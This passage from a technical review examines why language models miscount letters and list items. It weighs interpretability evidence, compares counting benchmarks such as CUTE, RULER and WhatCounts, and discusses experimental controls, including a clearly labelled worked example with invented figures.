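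But these controls do not show that the low alignment causes the wrong answers. A cosine of 0.115 corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees, so even a direction that matters for the output can be nearly perpendicular to its rows. When Garcia trained the digit rows on counting examples, accuracy rose from about 25% to 51.5%, but the cosine reached only 0.028, which is still below the 0.032 that Garcia gives as the upper limit for the misaligned models.

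The successful attention fix is harder to reconcile with the idea that orthogonality is the obstacle. After that training, the model answered correctly, but its early count direction was still as orthogonal as before, with a cosine at layer 2 of 0.0070 compared with 0.0089 earlier. Garcia replies that the fix acts later in the network. In the last layer, the median rank of the correct digit among all tokens improved from about 56,000th to first.

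That rank does not track accuracy well, however. Garcia also trained other parts of the model in the same way, with one run for each:

| Part trained | Accuracy in free generation | Rank of the correct digit in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 49.5% | 1 |
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Queries | 67.0% | 14 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| Values | 68.0% | 229 |
| MLP blocks | 96.0% | 3,384 |

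Training the keys gave the best rank but the lowest accuracy, while training the MLP blocks gave the worst rank but the highest accuracy. Rank and accuracy can diverge if a model writes something else, such as a space, before the digit. In a web post also called *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia says the MLP result at first seemed to require reworking the paper, but now argues that it strengthens the geometric account, because MLP training improves the model's general capacity while attention training improves the route from the count to the output.

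Both routes may exist. But if a model can answer 96% of questions correctly when the correct digit ranks low and 49.5% when it ranks at the top, this kind of alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for good counting. The rank also depends heavily on how Garcia measured it. In another of the paper's analyses, the correct digit ranks between 9th and 93rd in the unmodified model, not around 56,000th.

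### What the interventions support

The best-supported claim is that late components can push a model towards a wrong count. Venkatesh changed answers by removing one MLP block, and Ait Hou and colleagues corrected some of Qwen's errors by reversing another. It is much less certain that these components replace a count the model could otherwise have used. Only Llama 3.2 3B came close to the right answers without its block, and Qwen2.5 32B lost more correct answers than it gained.

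Garcia's retrained rows and the output correction by Sunnam and colleagues show that a different readout can extract the right count from the final vector. The evidence that orthogonality causes the failure comes from cosines and probes, but the attention fix is evidence against that explanation in the early layers. The claim that late layers suppress correct letter counts rests mainly on probes and the logit lens, because Datta and colleagues did not remove those layers.

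Most of the models in these studies are small, date from 2024, or both. The largest is gpt-oss-120b, which Dai and Fan examined, and Garcia's Qwen3 models are from 2025. Datta and colleagues argue that greater size does not help, but their largest model has 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the letter-counting questions in CharBench correctly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that small models from the newer Qwen3.5 family also do well on short lists. The studies show how a model can miscount ten apples, but current leading models may miscount long lists for other reasons.

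## What counting benchmarks measure

A model can miscount because it doesn't know which letters a token contains, because it misses an item or includes one that doesn't belong, because it loses the total, or because it has the total but writes a different number. A low score doesn't show which of these went wrong, and a high score can mislead because a model can pass some tests with a rough estimate or without computing a total.

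### Tests of letters inside tokens

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), an early benchmark for letter knowledge, tests whether models can spell and edit words but has no counting questions. Many of its 14 question types come in pairs that apply the same operation to letters and to words. Sims and colleagues, who also used the benchmark, give the example of deleting every e from "there" and every "the" from "the sky is blue". A model that can delete words but not letters has understood the instruction, so its difficulty probably lies with the letters. Edman and colleagues found that most models seemed to know how their tokens are spelled but could not use this knowledge to edit text.

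Hou and colleagues designed SubTokenTest around practical tasks in which hidden letters might cause failures. Its ten tasks cover typing logs, ciphers, DNA and protein sequences, text with look-alike characters, masking of phone and card numbers, aligned tables, tree diagrams, game maps, boards for the game Gomoku, and pairs of symbol grids that differ in a few places. The researchers classify only the tables, maps and Gomoku boards as involving character counting. The model has to give a count only in questions about maps from the game FrozenLake, where it says how many times an element appears.

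GPT-4 answered 75% of these map-counting questions correctly, but only 25% of the questions about the relative position of two elements. Qwen2.5 7B scored 65% and 0%. Each score seems to come from only about 20 questions, but the differences are large. For these models, finding an element's coordinates was harder than counting.

Two of the typing tasks show why a low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks letter knowledge. In one, the model writes a word as it would appear after each keystroke (p, pe, per and so on). In the other, it reads a log of keystrokes and backspaces and gives the final text. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4 got 86% and 90% right on the first task, but both got 0% on the second. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which reason in writing, scored at least 94% on both. The main difficulty may have been carrying out a series of deletions without intermediate notes. More reasoning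 also helped on Gomoku boards with diagonal lines. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 42% with a low reasoning setting and 97% with a high one, which used more than six times as many tokens.

Hou and colleagues also trained linear probes on Qwen2.5 7B to predict how many times each character occurs in a string, using the vector at the string's last token. They tested 39,831 English words, the same words with look-alike characters, random letter strings of the same lengths, and strings of random symbols. The probes did much better than probes trained on shuffled vectors, and most of the information appeared within the first two or three layers. The probes predicted counts better for ordinary words and symbols than for altered words, and worst for random letters. The symbol strings used only 17 different characters, so repeats were more common and the symbol scores are not strictly comparable with the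 letter scores.

### Tests of finding items and adding them up

Object counting is one of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which early language models had not outperformed the average human rater. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) describes the task as totaling one category in a list of items with quantities. In "a cabbage, four carrots and two chairs", for example, there are 1 + 4 = 5 vegetables. The text states the quantities, so the model has to sort the items by category and add the quantities.

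Models sometimes add up the counts incorrectly. In an example from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), GPT-4o listed four carrots, three cauliflowers and one each of seven other vegetables, then gave the total as 15 instead of 14. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks had become too easy for leading models by 2025, but researchers can make object counting harder by adding items. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) used versions with 10 to 50 objects.

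Despite its name, *Counting-Stars* tests how well a model finds facts in a long text and does not require it to count. Song, Zheng and Luo (2024) inserted 32 sentences into a long text, each reporting how many stars a little penguin had counted. The model has to list the 32 numbers but, according to the prompt, need not add them. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 83% of the numbers in the English version. It found 37% in a harder version, where each sentence also contained a wrong number that the penguin had corrected.

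*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes two tasks that do involve frequencies. The model receives a long list of words and has to name the ten most common in one task and the three most common in the other. Neither task requires the model to give a number, and they are only two of RULER's 13 tasks, so they have little effect on the overall score. Developers still use the benchmark. For example, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports RULER results for inputs of up to 32,768 tokens.

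A rough estimate is enough for the ten-word task. According to *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), which adapts the task to 26 languages, the common words appear 30 times each and the others 3 times. A model could underestimate every common word by a factor of three, overestimate every other word by the same factor, and still rank them correctly, with estimates of 10 and 9. The task only requires comparing proportions, which attention heads can do without computing totals. The adapted benchmark also has a version with frequencies of 20 and 10, which was difficult for models even in short texts.

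*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) introduces WhatCounts, a benchmark where exact totals matter more. It uses lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and symbols. Each list contains items of one kind, separated by vertical bars, with no duplicates or distractors. The lists range from about ten items to more than 600.

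The table compares these benchmarks with the tests described earlier. Every test that requires a number also depends on the model's ability to write it out.

| Test | Letters inside tokens | Finding the right items | Keeping a total | Writing a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in whole words, as in CharBench | Yes | Yes | Yes, but usually a small one | Yes |
| Letters with separators | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
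| CUTE | In the letter questions | In some questions | No | No |
| SubTokenTest | Yes | In most tasks | In three of ten tasks | Only in some map questions |
| BIG-Bench Hard object counting | No | Yes | Adding stated quantities | Yes |
| RULER, most common words | No | Yes | An estimate is enough | No |
| Counting-Stars | No | Yes | No | No, only copying numbers |
| Records hidden in long text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
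| WhatCounts and other lists of distinct items | No | Only where each item ends | Yes | Yes |
| Counting capacity | No | Only where each item ends | Yes | Yes |
| Line breaking | Only token lengths | No | An estimate is usually enough | No |

### Controls and what they change

Researchers can try to separate these abilities by changing one part of a test and keeping the rest the same, but in practice every such change also affects something else.

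| Change to the test | What it is for | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spell the word out | Removing the need to know the letters in each token | The input is longer and the model has more units to add |
| Use another symbol or separator | Checking whether the total depends on the text | Tokens may merge differently, and some symbols are less familiar |
| Match lists by their number of tokens | Removing the effect of input length | Lists of short items contain more items |
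| Alter or invent words | Ruling out memorised answers | The word splits into unusual tokens whose letters the model may not know |
| Ask for the number in another format | Finding errors in writing the answer | The new format may need more tokens or less information |
| Turn reasoning on | Giving the model room for a tally | The model can also spell words out, lose its place or run out of tokens |
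| Provide a programming tool | Removing the need to count | The model has to choose the tool and give it the right list |

The problem with matching tokens affects WhatCounts. Ríos-García and colleagues compared lists with the same number of tokens to test whether some kinds of item are harder to count only because they take up more tokens. Chemical names in their data average about 41 tokens and symbols about 3, so a list of 1,000 tokens holds about 24 chemical names but more than 200 symbols. Accuracy still differed between kinds of item, and in most models the differences were larger than before matching. This could be because the number of items now differed too. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the number of items fixed and comparing short and long items of the same kind, such as brief and lengthy addresses.

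Changing the answer format has a similar weakness. When Dai and Fan asked for counts in words instead of digits, the counting capacity of seven model configurations was 0.80 to 1.28 times its usual value, with a median of 1.00, so writing digits was not what limited these models. Asking for only the last digit is a less direct check, because a model can answer by counting from 0 to 9 repeatedly without ever computing the full total.

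Rewording the question checks whether a result depends on a particular prompt. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* found that the tendency towards even numbers persisted under three other wordings in two Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B. It also persisted in Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma when the researchers presented the task as giving the number of arguments for a software tool. But when the same items appeared in a paragraph about a warehouse inventory, Qwen2.5 32B counted only 13% of the even-length lists correctly, compared with nearly all of them in the plain format. The paragraph may have made the items harder to find, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model adds.

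Ríos-García and colleagues gave models a Python tool and asked them to submit each list together with its length. Accuracy rose, but the differences between kinds of item grew, even though a short program can count any list exactly. A model could still fail to use the tool or make mistakes when copying the items into the program, and a list of 600 addresses leaves many chances for such mistakes. With the tool available, the score no longer measures the model's own counting.

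### A worked example

Suppose researchers choose 300 ten-letter words that contain a given letter once, twice or three times, with 100 words of each kind. They test each word in three versions. For "strawberry", these are:

1. The whole word, with the question of how many r's it contains.
2. The letters s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y, with separators that keep each one a separate token.
3. A list in which a common word replaces each letter: stone, table, river, apple, window, bread, engine, river, river, yellow. The question is how many times "river" occurs.

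The last two versions have the same length and the same pattern of repeats. The models and figures below are invented. A model that always answered "2" would score 33% on every version.

| Invented model | Whole words | Spelled-out words | Word lists | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 95% | It lacks information about the letters in its tokens |
| B | 60% | 62% | 60% | It has trouble finding or adding items in any format |
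| C | 60% | 62% | 95% | It has trouble with letters even when it can see them |
| D | 95% | 60% | 60% | It recalls the counts for whole words without adding |

Model A is the clearest case, because spelling the words out raised its score even though it made the input longer. If looking up letters and adding them fail independently, then

P(whole word correct) = P(lookup correct) × P(addition correct)

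Taking the spelled-out score as the chance of adding correctly gives a lookup success rate of 0.60 / 0.95, or about 63%.

The same calculation can give a misleading result for model B. It gives 0.60 / 0.62 = 97%, which suggests that the model knows nearly all the letters. But the whole word may be only three tokens, while the spelled-out word has ten letters. If model B always adds three numbers correctly but adds ten correctly only 62% of the time, its lookup success rate on whole words is 60%. In that case, errors from adding more numbers cancel the benefit of seeing the letters. Asking for the number of r's in each token separately would distinguish the two explanations.

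Model C's results could mean that single letters are harder to match than words, perhaps because a letter such as "a" has other uses. They could also mean that the model's training data contained more lists of words than of letters. Repeating the test with digits or symbols instead of letters would help distinguish these explanations.

Model D might have memorised facts about common words. Invented words would test this, but only if the model could still spell them correctly.

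### Right answers without counting

Memorisation is the most obvious way to get a count right without counting, and developers seem to have trained models on the strawberry question itself. A model can also be right by chance if it habitually gives the same number. On longer lists, Gemma 2 9B tended to give one mid-range number whatever the length, according to *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. Its accuracy was 30 percentage points higher on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items than on lists of 10, 12 and 14, because that number happened to be correct for some of the odd-length lists, not because the model was better at counting them.

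Benchmarks that use round list lengths can also overstate how well models count. In WhatCounts, more than half of every model's wrong answers were multiples of ten, compared with about a tenth if the errors were spread evenly. Suppose a model answers "100" whenever it sees a long list. It would score 100% on a benchmark whose long lists all have 100 items, but only about 3% (1 in 31) if their lengths were spread evenly from 85 to 115. Ríos-García and colleagues varied the lengths of their lists for this reason.

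Accuracy at a single length is weak evidence that a model can count, so researchers also need its answers at neighbouring lengths. If a model answers "11" for lists of 10, 11 and 12 items, its correct answers at 11 are no evidence of counting.

Estimates are harder to detect, because a good estimate changes with the true total. They matter most when the task accepts a range of answers, as RULER's word-frequency tasks effectively do. Rounding can also turn a close estimate into an exact answer on short lists. An estimate with a typical error of 5% would usually round to the right number for a list of 5 items, but rarely for a list of 100. Researchers therefore need long lists to tell counting from estimation.

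### Whether models have a general counting skill

Counting ten cities should be no harder than counting ten chemicals if a model can apply the same procedure to any list. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that models have no such procedure because their accuracy depends on what they count. For each model, they calculated the gap between its accuracy on the easiest and the hardest kind of item:

gap = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

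The gap was about 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot. The researchers' headline figure of over 40% therefore comes from o3 alone.

Some gap would appear even if all six kinds of item were equally difficult, because the calculation compares the best and worst of six scores. With 80 questions per kind, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about 14 points. The gaps for DeepSeek and Kimi are therefore weak evidence, but those for o3 and Claude are too large to explain by chance. With more reasoning, o3's accuracy hardly changed and its gap tended to grow.

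The differences may have little to do with meaning. Ríos-García and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each item, which makes a name or address meaningless but keeps the number of items the same. Accuracy changed substantially in the three models they could test. But when they also told the models which separator to look for, the results were close to those for unshuffled lists. The researchers suggest that the models respond to token patterns rather than to what the items mean. For example, chemical names contain many brackets, digits and hyphens, which could make the end of an item harder to detect.

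They tried to rule out unclear boundaries as the cause by asking the models to tag every item. All the models except o3 tagged better than they counted. But a model writes its tags one item at a time, whereas a direct answer requires it to recognise all the items at once, so success at tagging doesn't guarantee success at counting. Putting the tags in the input is a fairer test. This reduced DeepSeek's gap from 14 points to 2.5 but barely changed the gaps for o3 and Claude, so unclear boundaries are unlikely to be the main reason for those two models' gaps.

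Other evidence suggests that models do not use a counting procedure that ignores content. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, found that accuracy depended on the wording of the question, the length of the list and the items in it. They warn against treating a result from one wording as a measure of the task in general. Dai and Fan's own measurements for the same model vary severalfold when the symbol or separator changes.

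Dai and Fan nevertheless argue that counting capacity is a stable property of a model, because the choice of model explained far more of the variation than the choice of symbol and separator. The models also kept much the same order across the eleven versions of the list, with agreement of 0.85 on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). If models had only unrelated habits for different symbols, their order should have changed much more.

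Models could keep the same order across versions of a task without using a general counting procedure. One model could be better than another at counting everything because it is larger or had more training, even if both count some symbols worse than others. Counting capacity tends to rise with model size (a correlation of 0.69 across 103 models). Dai and Fan's versions were also all rows of one repeated item, which leaves out most of the variety in WhatCounts.

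Dai and Fan also tested the models on six tasks with grids of digits, from counting the cells with a given digit to applying a recolouring rule. The tasks ranked the models almost identically, with an agreement of 0.86, but each task, even the one that involves counting, agreed only moderately with counting capacity. They conclude that the grid tasks measure an ability related to counting capacity but distinct from it.

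The evidence supports a limited version of each view. Models differ consistently in how long a row of repeated items they can count. But accuracy with one kind of item poorly predicts accuracy with another, and no result so far shows a procedure that works equally well on any content. The studies also tested different models on different tasks. Testing one large group of models on letter counts, mixed lists and rows of identical items, with matched totals, would show whether the models that do best on one kind of counting also do best on the others.
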